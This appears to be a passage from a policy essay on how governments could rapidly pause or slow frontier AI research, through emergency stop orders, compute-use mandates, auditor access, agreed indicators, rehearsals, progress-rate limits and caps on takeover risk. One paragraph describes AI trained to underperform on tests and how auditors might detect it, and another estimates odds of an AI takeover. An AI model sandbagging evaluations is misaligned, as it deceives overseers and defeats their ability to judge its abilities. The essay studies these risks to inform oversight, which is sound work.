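To stop AI research within weeks, a law would need broad coverage, an official who can order a stop, and a standard for how much evidence justifies one. The order would have to take effect immediately, with any court review coming afterwards. The order should expire unless someone renews it, since Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use such powers to slow every company except a favourite.

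A simple order is easier to enforce. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The companies could keep earning money but couldn't train new models, and auditors would only have to check how the computing power was used. Companies might prepare training data beforehand, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, so the order would work better as a stopgap than as a lasting ban.

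Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already impose such a pause with little setup. That may be true in practice, but no federal law clearly authorises it. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which MINT mentions, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, but this is useful only if an official can order them to do so. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments approve some AI development in advance and require data centres to report how customers use them. Companies would then have to wait for approval before continuing, so the government would not have to catch up with them.

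### Indicators agreed beforehand

Cutting detection time from 11 months to two would require companies to report every month and give independent auditors permanent access to their internal models and records. The indicators should include the share of research that AI does alone, AI's effect on research speed, and the results of tests on new models. Officials would also have to agree in advance on what happens when the indicators conflict. For example, the law could require a temporary pause whenever two indicators crossed their limits, and give the company a month to show that it was a false alarm.

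A company might train its AI to do badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks, which should reveal hidden ability, and by using other AIs to search the company's research records for signs of it.

The limits should also be set lower than the level that governments fear. If a lower trigger came five months before the Automated Coder, a 14-month response would be too late about 23% of the time on Lifland's forecast, instead of 34%. A fast response using powers granted in advance would finish before the Automated Coder arrived. But lower limits would cause more false alarms, and companies would bear the cost.

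### Rehearsals

Officials can practise the decision before they have to make it. Chan and colleagues recommend war games, emergency plans and arrangements with data centres to pause particular AI research. An exercise would save weeks in a real crisis only if it used the actual draft order and the officials who would sign it. Companies should also practise stopping a real training cluster, to find problems that a written plan would miss, such as the absence of the person with the necessary password.

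The United States and China could prepare in the same way. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the two countries use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid progress and prepare verification methods. For a treaty to take effect within a few months, negotiators would need an almost complete text, inspectors with agreed access and a list of the data centres to visit. Without those, even two willing governments would probably spend the first months arguing about what to inspect.

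### Limits on the speed of progress

A limit on how fast AI may improve would reduce the harm from slow detection. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies should use an AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If training a successor takes three months, this rule would lengthen each generation from about three months to about a year. If each generation brought a tenfold gain, a millionfold gain would then take six years instead of 18 months. In practice it would take less than six years, because people and older AIs would keep making improvements during the wait.

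This rule would also let the public see a model before it could speed up the company's research. It restricts progress most when takeoff is fast, so people who expect a slow one have less reason to object. To enforce it, auditors would need to recognise when a company was using an AI for research, and the rule would have to specify whether safety testing counted as research.

Alternatively, a government could require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Companies would have little reason to disguise ordinary research as safety work, because their competitors would get the results. This requirement would be simpler to check than the nine-month rule, but Lifland and colleagues expect most of the extra time to come while AI is still relatively weak.

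They would ideally limit the risk directly, with outside assessors estimating how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe. Their example allows each of three companies about a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Over 18 months, that gives about a 42% chance that at least one of them causes it (1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42). They consider this enormously high, though they intend it as an improvement on a hypothetical 75%. Assessors would also need years of practice before anyone could trust them to distinguish 1% from 2%, so this limit is a poor choice for a government that needs something to work within months.

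Governments may not have much time to prepare. In the AI Futures Project's spring update, the earliest median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, about 18 months after December 2026. SB 53 took 12 months from proposal to first duty and the RAISE Act takes 22, so a law creating advance powers might take effect after the milestone it was meant to prepare for.
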